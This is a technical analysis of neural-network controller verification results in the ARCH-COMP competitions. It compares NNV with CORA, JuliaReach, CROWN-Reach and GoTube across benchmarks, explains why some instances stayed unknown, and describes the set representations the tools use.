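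The earlier plant ẋ = u, with u = −x and a control step of 0.5 s, violates the requirement that x be at most 0.9 at the end of the step, because a start at 2 leads to 1. For the initial set [1, 2], the crude tool that combines every state with every input computes [0, 1.5]. This range contains both permitted and forbidden values, so the result is inconclusive. For the smaller initial set [1.95, 2], the tool computes [0.95, 1.025]. Every value in this range exceeds 0.9, which proves a violation even though the tool is no more precise. For an initial set [2 − w, 2], the computed lower bound is 1 − w, so the tool proves a violation for any width w below 0.1.

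Even a precise tool needs the smaller region if it relies on this test, because the true reachable set from [1, 2] is [0.5, 1], which lies partly inside the permitted range. A set that is partly inside and partly outside that range proves a violation only if the set is known to be exact.

### Why small start regions suit conservative tools

Most sources of excess disappear when the run starts from a single state. Each neuron's input then has one value, so no triangle relaxation is needed. The linearisation remainder across the width of the set is zero, and losing the link between state and control input adds no error because each has only one value. Rounding and the plant's motion within each time step still cause small errors, which later steps can amplify.

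Refuting a property also takes far fewer runs than proving one. In the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9x(k), a tool that drops the link between state and input multiplies the radius by 2.1 per step. A start region with radius 0.00001 grows to a radius of only 0.017 after ten steps. A safety proof at that precision would need 100,000 such regions to cover the initial set from −1 to 1, but a refutation needs only one, provided the tool can find a region that leads to a violation.

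Disturbances are also easier to handle. A safety proof must hold for every permitted disturbance, but a single one is enough to prove a violation, so the tool can fix the disturbance in advance.

*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a refutation that seems to skip this reasoning. GoTube, a statistical tool that encloses trajectories with a chosen confidence (90% in that competition), stopped its airplane analysis after one time step because the enclosure already violated the specification. An enclosure that extends beyond the safe states does not prove a violation, but other tools confirmed the verdict by finding trajectories that violate the specification.

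### How the tools look for violations

Four tools in the 2025 competition analysed the loop with held inputs, each using a different method. The times in the table come from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

| Tool | How it finds a start | How it checks the violation | Airplane | Double pendulum, "more robust" controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | random simulations | reachability analysis of the violating run | 2.7 s | 5.2 s |
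| JuliaReach | a chosen point, here the highest value of every uncertain state | a computed set around the run | 4.7 s | 0.8 s |
| CROWN-Reach | sampling | simulation only | 5.6 s | 1.2 s |
| NNV | a smaller initial region | reachable sets from that region | 36 s | unknown |

CORA's developers add the second step because simulations are not sound. A simulator only approximates the solution of the plant's equations, so if a run exceeds a limit by less than the numerical error, the real system may stay within the limit. JuliaReach avoids this problem by computing a set around the run from the start. CROWN-Reach's refutations are weaker proofs, but numerical error is unlikely to explain them when two tools with rigorous checks reach the same verdict. Sasaki and colleagues report that all three tools refuted both benchmarks again in 2026 using the same methods.

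The airplane refutation goes beyond the automatic random simulations that Tran and colleagues described in 2020. The NNV team presumably chose the smaller region by hand.

### Complete counterexample sets

Exact stars keep the weights of the network's original inputs, so for a ReLU network on its own, a tool can use them to find every input that causes a violation. It adds the unsafe condition to each output star's constraints, then applies the combined constraints to the original input star.

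Take the earlier function f(x) = ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x − ½) on [−1, 1], and call outputs of 0.8 or more unsafe. The exact algorithm produces three pieces:

- For x ≤ −½ the output is 0, so no input is unsafe.
- Between −½ and ½ the output is x + ½, so inputs from 0.3 upwards are unsafe.
- For x ≥ ½ the output is 1, so every input is unsafe.

The complete counterexample set is [0.3, 1]. The approximate star gives [0.067, 1]. It wrongly includes inputs between 0.067 and 0.3, but it proves that all inputs below 0.067 are safe, so a search for violations can ignore them.

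In a closed loop, this is possible only with a discrete-time linear plant and a piecewise linear network, where exact analysis applies. The tool must also carry the weights of the initial set through every control step, however many stars that produces. If it encloses the stars in a new box after each step, the new weights describe positions in that box and no longer identify the starting states. Tran and colleagues write that NNV can construct the complete set for cruise control with the linear plant, but the verdicts they report come from the approximate method.

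### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS, the competition's aircraft-avoidance benchmark, comes close to meeting these conditions. Its plant runs in discrete time, and nine ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory, choose a new advisory every second. The intruder aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten steps.

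The pilot may respond to most advisories with one of several accelerations. To simplify the problem, most tools fix the choice to either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. These two strategies, combined with four descent speeds, give eight instances.

NNV refuted five of them in 3.4 to 3.6 s each. A short calculation reproduces the pattern. It assumes that the networks tell the pilot to stop descending or to climb from the first second onwards, so the aircraft accelerates upwards at 7/24 g under the middle strategy and 1/4 g under the worst-case strategy. The table gives the smallest vertical separation at the sampled times, over the range of starting altitudes.

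| Descent speed (ft/s) | Middle strategy (ft) | NNV's verdict | Worst-case strategy (ft) | NNV's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 108.8–112.8 | verified | 106.1–110.1 | verified |
| 22.5 | 102.8–106.8 | verified | 97.7–101.7 | falsified |
| 25.5 | 94.8–98.8 | falsified | 88.7–92.7 | falsified |
| 28.5 | 85.8–89.8 | falsified | 79.4–83.4 | falsified |

In four of the refuted instances, every starting altitude leads to a violation, so even a somewhat loose set could lie entirely inside the forbidden zone. At 22.5 ft/s with the worst-case strategy, only starts with the intruder less than about 131.3 ft below lead to a violation, so the set extends across the boundary. The overlap still proves a violation if the computed set is exact. Exactness is easy to achieve here because each step shifts the altitude interval without adding excess, as long as the network gives the same advisory for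 every altitude in the set.

We can therefore learn little from these refutations about how conservative NNV is on non-linear plants. They also apply to the benchmark's original requirement, which covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, because one permitted choice that leads to a violation is enough to refute it. The proofs do not automatically apply to that requirement, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in one second also affects later advisories and so may not be the worst choice over ten seconds.

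### The airplane

The airplane benchmark has a non-linear plant with twelve state variables. The three velocity components and the roll, pitch and yaw angles each start between 0 and 1, and all other variables start at zero. For 2 s, the sideways position and the three angles must stay between −1 and 1, so some initial angles are already at the limit.

JuliaReach starts with all six uncertain variables at 1 and finds that the sideways position leaves its range within seven control steps, or 0.7 s. The benchmark's equations make this plausible. From that starting point, the airplane initially moves sideways at about 1.27 units per second, so at constant speed it would reach the limit after 0.8 s.

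NNV proved the violation by computing reachable sets from a smaller initial region, which the reports do not specify. This took 8 s in 2024 and 36 s in 2025. A 2024 plot enlarges the range of roll angles between 0.99 and 1.01, which suggests that NNV's violation involves the roll angle rather than the sideways position. If so, the whole computed set must lie above the limit of 1 at some moment. The computed set must therefore extend below the true set by less than the distance between the true set and the limit.

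NNV can refute a non-linear benchmark with its set-based method, as it did on a twelve-state plant. The same method was available for the double pendulum.

### The double pendulum with the "more robust" controller

The double pendulum has two linked rods with a motor torque at each joint. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1 and 1.3, and the "more robust" controller must keep all four between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s, or 20 control steps. It fails. CROWN-Reach refutes the requirement with a simulation from the single corner (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), and JuliaReach proves that a run from the same corner violates it within 18 control steps. (The "less robust" controller has a looser requirement, with limits of −1.7 and 2, which JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both proved.)

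NNV left this instance unknown, and the 2025 report generally attributes NNV's unknown results to conservativeness. Conservativeness cannot explain why NNV failed to prove the requirement, because the requirement is false and no sound tool could prove it. It can explain why an analysis of the full initial set did not refute the requirement, since the computed set would only partly overlap the unsafe states. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also compute over-approximations, but they avoided this problem by examining individual runs.

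NNV's search for a violation must therefore have failed or never taken place. Random simulation can miss a violation near a corner. If only starts in the top 10% of all four ranges led to violations, a random start would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, and 1,000 simulations would miss them all about 90% of the time. If the top 30% of each range led to violations, the chance of missing them all would be below 0.1%. CORA's random simulations did find a violation, so a very small violating region is less likely, unless CORA samples corners more often than other areas.

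There is also some evidence that the NNV team made no serious attempt on this instance. In the 2024 results, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list a time of 0.000 s for all eight of NNV's unknown instances, including this one. Rounding cannot explain these times, since NNV's fastest settled instance that year took 2.72 s. But the zeros may be placeholders for runs that timed out or that the team left out of the submission, so they do not prove that nobody tried. The 2025 table omits the unknown instances.

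NNV could find the violation by simulating from the corner (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), but that would not test the explanation. To test it, NNV would have to run its normal set-based analysis from the corner, or from a tiny box next to it, for up to 20 control steps. Even if the width doubled at every step, a box 0.000001 wide would grow to only 0.26 after 18 steps, not counting new errors. Those errors would come mainly from the plant's motion rather than the width of the set, so shorter time steps in CORA would remove much of them.

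If the computed set lies entirely outside the permitted range at some step, NNV is precise enough to refute the requirement, and the unknown verdict comes from the choice of starting region. If the set still overlaps the permitted range at every step, even with short time steps, conservativeness explains the unknown verdict for this instance.

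## What NNV proved, refuted and left open in the ARCH competition

NNV left eight instances unknown in 2025, including the double pendulum with the "more robust" controller. The table shows these eight and the 15 that NNV settled, along with the verdicts of three other tools, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list them. V means verified, F falsified and ? unknown, and a dash means the tool's team listed no result. "Uncertain variables" is the number of state variables that start with a range of values instead of a single one. The number of control steps is the time horizon divided by the length of a step.

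| Instance | Uncertain variables | Control steps | Plant | NNV | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 50 | nearly linear | V | V | V | V |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 20 | nearly linear | V | V | V | V |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 10 | nearly linear | V | V | V | V |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 10 | nearly linear | V | V | V | V |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | non-linear | V | V | V | V |
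| Navigation, robust controller | 2 | 30 | non-linear | V | V | V | V |
| Airplane | 6 | 20 | non-linear | F | F | F | F |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 19.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | V | V | V | V |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 22.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | V | V | V | V |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 25.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | F | F | F | F |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 28.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | F | F | F | F |
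| VerticalCAS, worst case, 19.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | V | V | V | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst case, 22.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | F | F | F | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst case, 25.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | F | F | F | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst case, 28.5 ft/s | 1 | 10 | discrete, linear | F | F | F | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | non-linear | ? | V | V | V |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 20 | non-linear | ? | ? | V | V |
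| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | 20 | non-linear | ? | F | F | F |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | non-linear | ? | V | V | V |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 50 | non-linear | ? | V | V | ? |
| Navigation, standard controller | 2 | 30 | non-linear | ? | V | V | ? |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | linear | ? | ? | – | ? |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | non-linear | ? | ? (V for a smaller initial set) | ? | – |

The table omits immrax, the fifth tool in the 2025 competition. Immrax assumes that the network updates the control input continuously, so its six results concern a different problem.

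NNV settled 15 instances, verifying nine and falsifying six. Counting only full initial sets, JuliaReach also settled 15, CORA 20 and CROWN-Reach 21. The tie between NNV and JuliaReach is misleading because more than half of NNV's verdicts come from VerticalCAS, and JuliaReach did not run the four worst-case VerticalCAS instances. On the 15 instances outside VerticalCAS, NNV settled 7, JuliaReach 11, CORA 12 and CROWN-Reach 13. None of the four tools' verdicts in the table contradict each other.

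### Where NNV succeeded

VerticalCAS leaves little room for excess. With time steps of one second, the intruder's relative altitude h and the pilot's climb rate v change according to

h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − ½a(k), v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k),

where a is the pilot's acceleration. As in the refutations above, each step only shifts the altitude interval while the network gives a single advisory, which CROWN-Reach, for example, checks every time.

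In cruise control, the air drag is the only non-linear term, and the margin is probably more than ten metres.

TORA is nearly linear too. The cart's position x₁ and speed x₂, and the angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄ of the rotating arm inside it, follow

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u.

The controller acts on the arm, which affects the cart only through the small term 0.1 sin x₃. In the tanh and sigmoid versions, the cart must reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 and a speed between −0.9 and −0.6 within 5 s. Without the sine term, a cart starting from the centre of the initial set is at position 0.21 and speed −0.85 after 5 s, so it almost reaches the goal without the controller. Even a tool with no information about the arm's angle would misplace the cart by only about 0.3 in either coordinate. That error is still too large for a goal 0.3 wide, so the tool has to track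 the arm to some extent, which may be why NNV had to split these initial sets.

(The description of the benchmark multiplies the network's output f by 11. In the 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that CROWN-Reach analysed the sigmoid controller with 22(f − 0.5) instead, following the specification used in the competition. With outputs between 0 and 1, the first formula could push the arm in only one direction.)

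The ReLU version starts from a larger set and runs for 20 s, but its looser limits of ±2 may explain why NNV apparently needed no split.

The single pendulum is non-linear. With the benchmark's parameters, its equation is θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T, where θ is the angle from upright and T is the torque. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s until 1 s. The plant is unstable, but without control a small deviation grows only about fourfold in one second. Because only two variables are uncertain, NNV could also split the initial set into 1,400 small squares. In a square with sides of 0.005, linearising 2 sin θ introduces an error of at most about 0.000006 rad/s².

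The navigation robot moves at speed ν in direction θ, and its network sets the rates at which both change. Both start at exactly zero, so again only two variables are uncertain, here the robot's coordinates. NNV verified the robust controller after splitting.

All the continuous-time plants for which NNV produced proofs are therefore either nearly linear or have two uncertain variables. The airplane has neither property, but NNV refuted that benchmark using a small starting region, which avoids most sources of over-approximation.

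### Testing single explanations

The number of control steps alone does not explain where NNV failed. Errors have more time to grow in a longer run, but NNV verified cruise control over 50 steps and failed on the double pendulum over 20. Other simple explanations have similar counterexamples.

| Suspected cause | NNV verified this instance despite it | NNV left this instance open without it |
|---|---|---|
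| 50 or more control steps | cruise control | both double pendulums, attitude control |
| Four or more uncertain variables | cruise control, TORA | navigation, standard controller |
| Clearly non-linear plant | single pendulum, navigation with the robust controller | docking |
| Smooth activation functions in the hidden layers | TORA, sigmoid | navigation, standard controller |

Network size matches the results somewhat better. The cruise control network has 100 neurons and the sigmoid TORA network has 60, while the attitude control and quadrotor networks have 192 each, the unicycle network 500 and the docking network 512. However, the two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with 128 hidden neurons, and NNV verified only one of them. The benchmark descriptions also omit the size of several networks, including the ReLU controller for TORA, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

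A combination of two features fits the open instances better than any single feature. Six of the eight have a non-linear plant and at least four uncertain variables, and NNV verified no instance with both features. The two exceptions are docking, whose plant is linear, and the standard navigation controller, which has two uncertain variables. Narrow sets are more useful when the plant is non-linear, but they take more computation as the number of uncertain variables grows.

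This explanation assumes that narrow parts require too much computation, which is not true of every open instance. The next table gives the number of parts that would result from NNV's usual part width of 0.005. It also compares the initial width of the variable with the least room to the width that the requirement allows. The table omits docking because its initial set mixes metres and metres per second on very different scales, and the "more robust" double pendulum because its requirement is false.

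| Open instance | Initial width | Allowed width | Parts of width 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 0.01 | no such limit; the system must avoid a box | 64 |
| Unicycle (sideways position) | 0.05 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Navigation, standard controller (position) | 0.2 | 1 | 1,600 |
| CartPole (position and angle) | 0.2 | 0.002 | 640,000 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 0.3 | 3.7 | 13 million |
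| Quadrotor (altitude) | 0.8 | 0.12 | 17 trillion |

NNV ran 768 parts for one version of TORA in about a minute. It could probably have handled 64 or 400 parts for the first two benchmarks, even if each run took much longer. A grid this fine is infeasible for the last two, CartPole and the quadrotor, which are also the only benchmarks whose sets must become narrower than they were at the start.

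Other tools settled six of the eight instances on the full initial set: the unicycle, both double pendulums, attitude control, the quadrotor and the standard navigation controller. In those six, the obstacle was NNV itself or the way its team used it, not a lack of margin. No tool that offers a full guarantee has settled docking or CartPole.

### Attitude control and the unicycle

The attitude control benchmark concerns the rotation of a rigid body. Its six variables are three angular velocities ω and three parameters ψ for the body's orientation, and a network with sigmoid neurons sets three torques every 0.1 s. For 3 s, the state must not enter an unsafe box. (The description adds that the aim is to show that the specification "does not hold", but three tools proved that it does.)

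This requirement is lenient in that a state is unsafe only if all six variables lie in their unsafe ranges at once, so a tool only has to show that at each moment one variable is outside its range. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved this in less than 6 s, and none reported a split.

Linearisation can hardly have stopped NNV at the beginning of the run, because each variable starts within 0.005 of its central value, and linearising a product such as ω₂ω₃ in the equations therefore causes an error of at most 0.000025. A lost link between state and control input is a more plausible cause. If the control input sets a variable's rate of change and corrects deviations at a rate of g per second, a tool without the link multiplies the variable's width by 1 + gδ in every control step of length δ. Over this benchmark's 30 steps, the width grows by a factor of 17 for g = 1 and 237 for g =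 2. With g = 2, a range 0.01 wide would grow to 2.4, far wider than the unsafe box. The network's actual gain is unknown, so this calculation shows only that moderate gains would be enough to cause the failure.

The margin may also be small. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that immrax found a counterexample when the network acts continuously. If so, changing only the timing of the control input moves some trajectories into the unsafe box, so they probably pass close to it when the input is held constant between control steps. This evidence is shaky, because immrax's own results section describes the same benchmark as verified.

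In the unicycle benchmark, the car gets a new acceleration and steering command every 0.2 s. Its two position coordinates, heading and speed must all be inside the goal region within 10 s. A disturbance of up to 0.0001 also acts on the acceleration, but over 10 s it can change the speed by at most 0.001 m/s and the position by at most 0.005 m.

According to JuliaReach's developers, simulations reach the goal only at the last moment, so the margin is small and the analysis needs high precision. Tools usually enclose the motion over short time intervals. If the car is still entering the goal during the final interval, even a very tight enclosure of that interval extends outside the goal. JuliaReach avoids this by evaluating its result at exactly 10 s. If NNV tested only the final interval, it would fail here even with no excess in its sets, but neither competition report describes how NNV checks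 this property.

Cruise control, like the unicycle, has 50 steps and four uncertain variables, but its requirement is looser. It limits a single combination of variables from one side, with metres to spare, while the unicycle's heading must end within 0.06 radians of zero. With a lost link and a modest gain of g = 0.5, the heading's range would grow from 0.01 to 1.17 radians over the 50 steps. A tool could make a similar error in cruise control and still succeed.

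For both benchmarks, the paper's explanation is believable but untested. If NNV failed with parts only 0.005 wide, its sets must grow very quickly. If nobody tried such parts, the unknown verdicts may reflect the chosen settings as much as the method.

### The "less robust" double pendulum and the quadrotor

With the "less robust" controller, the double pendulum must keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s. Its equations contain sines, cosines, products and squares of angular velocities, and a fraction whose denominator depends on the difference between the angles. One term, 2 sin θ, also appears in the single pendulum's equations. Linearising that term alone over an unsplit set 0.3 wide leaves a remainder of up to 0.0225 rad/s², which is 3,600 times as much as in one of NNV's small squares for the single pendulum.

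CORA could not verify this instance either, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach had to split the initial set. NNV uses CORA's older zonotope method for the plant, so over-approximation of the plant is the most likely reason NNV returned "unknown". Splitting the initial set as finely as for the single pendulum would take NNV more than ten days, even if each part took no longer than it did there. But CROWN-Reach needed only 225 parts, so a coarser grid and a tighter plant analysis might be enough for NNV too.

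Six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables are uncertain at the start, each by ±0.4. The controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s, so the width of the altitude range must shrink from 0.8 to at most 0.12.

A tool that drops the link between state and control input cannot reproduce this shrinking. Near level flight, thrust changes the vertical speed, which changes the altitude. If the tool treats thrust as independent of the state, adding its range can only widen the computed set. The final altitude range is then at least as wide as the initial altitude range plus 5 s times the initial width of the vertical speed range, or 0.8 + 5 · 0.8 = 4.8. Splitting the initial set reduces this sum, but reaching 0.12 takes about 900 parts for these two variables alone, before counting the thrust range or the other four uncertain variables.

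CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property, so excess in the computed sets is a convincing explanation for NNV's result on the quadrotor.

### CartPole

CartPole combines a very small target with a plant that quickly amplifies errors. Near the upright position, the benchmark's equation for the pole is approximately

ẍ₃ = 30.6x₃ − 0.2ẋ₃ + (effect of the control input),

where x₃ is the pole's angle. Without control, a small deviation doubles about every 0.13 s, or every six to seven control steps. The requirement applies only after 400 steps, and 8 s of uncontrolled growth would multiply an error by more than 10¹⁸. The computed set must instead shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in position and angle, and then stay that small for another 100 steps.

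CORA's result qualifies the earlier suggestion that frequent control steps make the tools more conservative. CORA verified CartPole over all 500 steps with every variable's initial range reduced to 40% of its original width. Its sets contract through the whole run if they start small enough, so the number of steps alone can't be the obstacle. The earlier loop with quadratic drag behaved the same way.

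The smaller initial set has 2.6% of the original volume. Splitting the original set into three along each dimension would give 81 boxes, each slightly smaller than the one CORA verified. If each box also took 241 s, the analysis would take about five and a half hours. But only the central box is known to be verifiable. The pole may have to travel further when it starts in an outer box, and one of those boxes could contain a violation.

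If the hand-over to CORA loses the link between state and control input, the instability matters more for NNV than the step count. No computationally feasible number of parts could then offset the resulting growth over 400 steps.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one that does not manoeuvre. Its relative motion follows the linear equations

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + u₁/12, ÿ = −2nẋ + u₂/12,

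where n = 0.001027 rad/s is the orbital rate, 12 kg is the mass, and a tanh network sets the forces u₁ and u₂ once per second. For 40 s, the speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2n times the distance to the target. This limit is non-linear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares.

The 2025 report gives two explanations for why nobody has solved it. In the general discussion, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the plant and controller comparatively simple and blame the non-linear specification. In the section on CORA, they write that "the reachable set explodes over time" although the simulations look stable.

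The specification can't cause such an explosion, because a tool computes the reachable set before it compares the set with the limit. The x axis of CORA's plot, which runs from −50 to 200 m, also suggests how large the set becomes. A spacecraft that respects the limit moves at most about 22 m in 40 s, so its x coordinate should stay roughly between 48 and 128 m.

The non-linear limit also doesn't necessarily make the final check loose. Interval arithmetic finds the highest speed and the shortest distance separately, but on the initial set both occur at the same corner, so this crude check gives the exact margin there, the 0.007 m/s mentioned earlier. JuliaReach also verified the same non-linear requirement after halving the initial velocities.

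The specification may still have kept some tools from producing any result. CROWN-Reach's team lists no result for docking, and the team behind the statistical tool GoTube could apply the safety property only to an initial set with half the original radius.

The small margin is a third obstacle, which neither account mentions. If the spacecraft started at the corner where x and y are both 70 m, moving towards the target at 0.28 m/s in each direction, and coasted, it would violate the requirement after about 11 s because the limit would fall faster than its speed. The network must brake in time, and the tool must prove that it does so in exactly these states. The initial set also includes states 150 m away and states moving in the opposite direction, for which the network may command something different. The tool must therefore preserve the link between state and control input, even though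 the plant is linear.

The explanation specific to CORA accounts for its failure better than the general one does. The same kind of growth is likely in NNV, but no published result shows it. The property itself may also be false, since no tool has proved it for the full initial set.

### How much evidence supports NNV's explanation

In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cover all eight open instances in one sentence, and the NNV plots in that report show only settled instances. For docking, by contrast, readers can compare CORA's computed set with simulations and see that the set is too large.

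Besides the running times of 0.000 s discussed earlier, the 2024 report includes a plot of NNV's analysis of the standard navigation controller, labelled with a question mark. NNV evidently did run on that instance, so the 0.000 s reported for it is not a real running time. The zeros for the other seven instances could equally be placeholders, which weakens the suspicion that the team never tried the "more robust" double pendulum.

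Tuning may have affected any of these results. The 2024 report says that many of the tools need manual tuning to perform well, and proposes a future comparison on unseen problems without it. A plot of NNV's reachable sets for attitude control, with the initial set split into 64 parts, would be more informative about the method than the verdict is.

### NNV's record since 2019

The first competition in this category, in 2019, had five benchmarks and three tools, and each tool verified fewer than two benchmarks on average. In 2023, the three tools were NNV, CORA and JuliaReach, and the ten benchmarks were carried over from 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). Two of the three tools verified more instances than the year before.

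In 2024, the organisers changed the specifications of three benchmarks and added navigation and CartPole, so totals from earlier years can't be compared with later ones. The initial set of the single pendulum also differs, with angles up to 1.2 radians in 2023 and up to 1.175 afterwards. According to the 2024 report, NNV had become up to ten times faster on the tanh and sigmoid versions of TORA, which implies that it had already analysed both in 2023.

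The 2024 and 2025 competitions used the same benchmarks and hardware. NNV reached the same verdict in both years on all 23 instances, and only its running times changed.

| Instance | NNV's time in 2024 (s) | NNV's time in 2025 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 471 | 99 |
| TORA, tanh | 282 | 64 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 411 | 118 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 1,903 | 405 |
| TORA, ReLU | 20 | 25 |
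| Cruise control | 25 | 27 |
| Airplane | 8 | 36 |

NNV became faster only on the four instances whose initial sets it split. For the pendulum and TORA, the reports give the same number of parts in both years, so NNV needed as many runs as before but finished them sooner. This suggests faster or more parallel code, and gives no evidence that the enclosures became tighter. Over the same period, CORA's result on the standard navigation controller went from unknown to verified through recursive splitting, and its time on the quadrotor fell from 215 s to 30 s.

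NNV did not compete in 2026, so its 2025 results remain its most recent. Researchers from Vanderbilt University still led the 2026 competition report. Sasaki and colleagues note that the verdicts of the other four tools were essentially unchanged. Docking stayed open, and CORA again verified CartPole only for the initial set reduced to 40%.

### GoTube's statistical results

GoTube took part only in 2024 and, unlike the other tools, gave probabilistic results. It starts from a ball of initial states and solves optimisation problems to find a tube that contains all trajectories from that ball with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the competition. But it does not pass errors from one time step to the next, so it avoids the wrapping effect and the accumulation of excess that affect the other tools.

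GoTube reached a verdict on the full initial set in 22 of the 23 instances, and its verdicts agree with those of tools with a full guarantee in every case those tools had settled by 2025. Among the eight instances NNV left open, GoTube verified the unicycle, the "less robust" double pendulum, attitude control, the quadrotor, the standard navigation controller and CartPole. It falsified the "more robust" double pendulum and verified docking only for the initial set with half the radius.

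A confidence of 90% is low for a safety argument. GoTube verified 15 instances on the full initial set, and if each tube had an independent 10% chance of missing some trajectory, we would expect one or two of the 15 to miss one. For several benchmarks, including the quadrotor and both navigation controllers, GoTube computed the tube only at selected times, leaving the motion in between unchecked. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the results impressive but warn that comparing them with the other tools' results may not be fair.

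For most of the open instances, GoTube adds little because other tools have proved the same verdict, before or since. The exception is CartPole, where GoTube gave the only positive verdict for the full initial set, in 40 s. This makes it more likely that the property is true and that over-approximation, rather than a hidden violation, has stopped NNV, CORA and CROWN-Reach from proving it.

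## Tools that keep more dependence, and controllers trained to be easier to verify

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also compute over-approximations, but each has settled instances that NNV left open. The four tools differ in how they pass sets between the network and the plant, so comparing them helps show where NNV loses precision. A user can also keep the tool and change the controller. The navigation benchmark shows how much this can help, because it includes two controllers trained differently for the same task.

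### Polynomial zonotopes in CORA

In a zonotope, each weight multiplies a single vector. The set therefore has flat faces, and a tool must over-approximate the curved sets that a non-linear plant produces. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the weights. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example

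x = (4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0),

where every weight ranges between −1 and 1. The set can be curved because α₁ and α₂ each appear in more than one term. A weight such as β₁, which appears in only one, typically stands for an error.

Substituting a polynomial zonotope into a polynomial gives another polynomial zonotope, so this operation need not add any excess. Activation functions are not polynomials, however. The method replaces each one with a quadratic function and adds an interval that covers the error. For ReLU with inputs between l < 0 and u > 0, one option is the parabola

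g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)²,

which is zero at x = l and equals ReLU at x = u. For the earlier neuron with inputs in [−1, 2], this gives g(x) = 2(x + 1)²/9, and ReLU is never more than 0.22 below the parabola or 0.125 above it. The resulting band has an area of about 1.04, compared with 1 for the star set's triangle and 2 for the zonotope's parallelogram. For a single ReLU neuron, then, this enclosure is no tighter than a star set. Its advantage appears when the set reaches a non-linear plant.

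Kochdumper and colleagues analyse a control step as follows:

1. They compute the network's output as a polynomial zonotope in the same weights α as the state.
2. They stack state and input into one joint set. Each choice of α then gives a state together with the input that belongs to it, apart from the neuron errors.
3. They treat the input as an additional state variable whose derivative is zero, and compute the motion of this larger system over the control step. Their method for the plant is polynomialization, which keeps the curvature of the plant's equations instead of putting it into an independent error set.
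4. They drop the input coordinates. The new state set is still a polynomial in α.

This is the remedy described earlier for the hand-over between NNV and CORA. It preserves the link between state and input only as accurately as the polynomial approximation allows. Each neuron's approximation error depends on the state, but the method gives the error a free weight, which treats it as independent and loses that part of the link. Order reduction can lose more.

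### Taylor models and zonotopes in JuliaReach

A Taylor model describes a set by polynomials over a fixed domain plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers all errors. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every control step. Schilling and colleagues designed the conversions to lose little:

1. The linear part of the Taylor model becomes a zonotope exactly, and a box encloses the non-linear part and the remainder.
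2. The zonotope passes through the network, which gives a zonotope of control inputs.
3. Order reduction brings this output into a special form with two vectors per input, which converts into a Taylor model exactly.
4. The tool keeps the old Taylor model for the state and attaches the new one for the inputs.

In one of their examples, the first coordinate is 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁², with both variables between −1 and 1. The last term ranges from 0 to 0.6, so the conversion to a zonotope replaces it with an independent ±0.3 and moves the centre from 1.7 to 2.0. This loses the information that the term is large only when x₁ is near −1 or 1.

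Because of the fourth step, that loss affects only the network analysis. The state keeps its original polynomials, including the non-linear links between state variables, and carries them into the next control step. But the input polynomials use their own new variables, so the link between state and input is lost. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, also write that the method retains first-order links in the set conversions but breaks the links that run through the network.

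JuliaReach still used this algorithm in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. It can therefore make a stable system look unstable by ignoring the dependence between the two x(k) terms, as in the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9x(k).

### Linear bounds in CROWN-Reach

CROWN-Reach builds on CROWN, a method that encloses each network output between two linear functions of the network's input. The tool uses Taylor models for the plant. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, it combines the two symbolically, meaning it inserts formulas rather than ranges.

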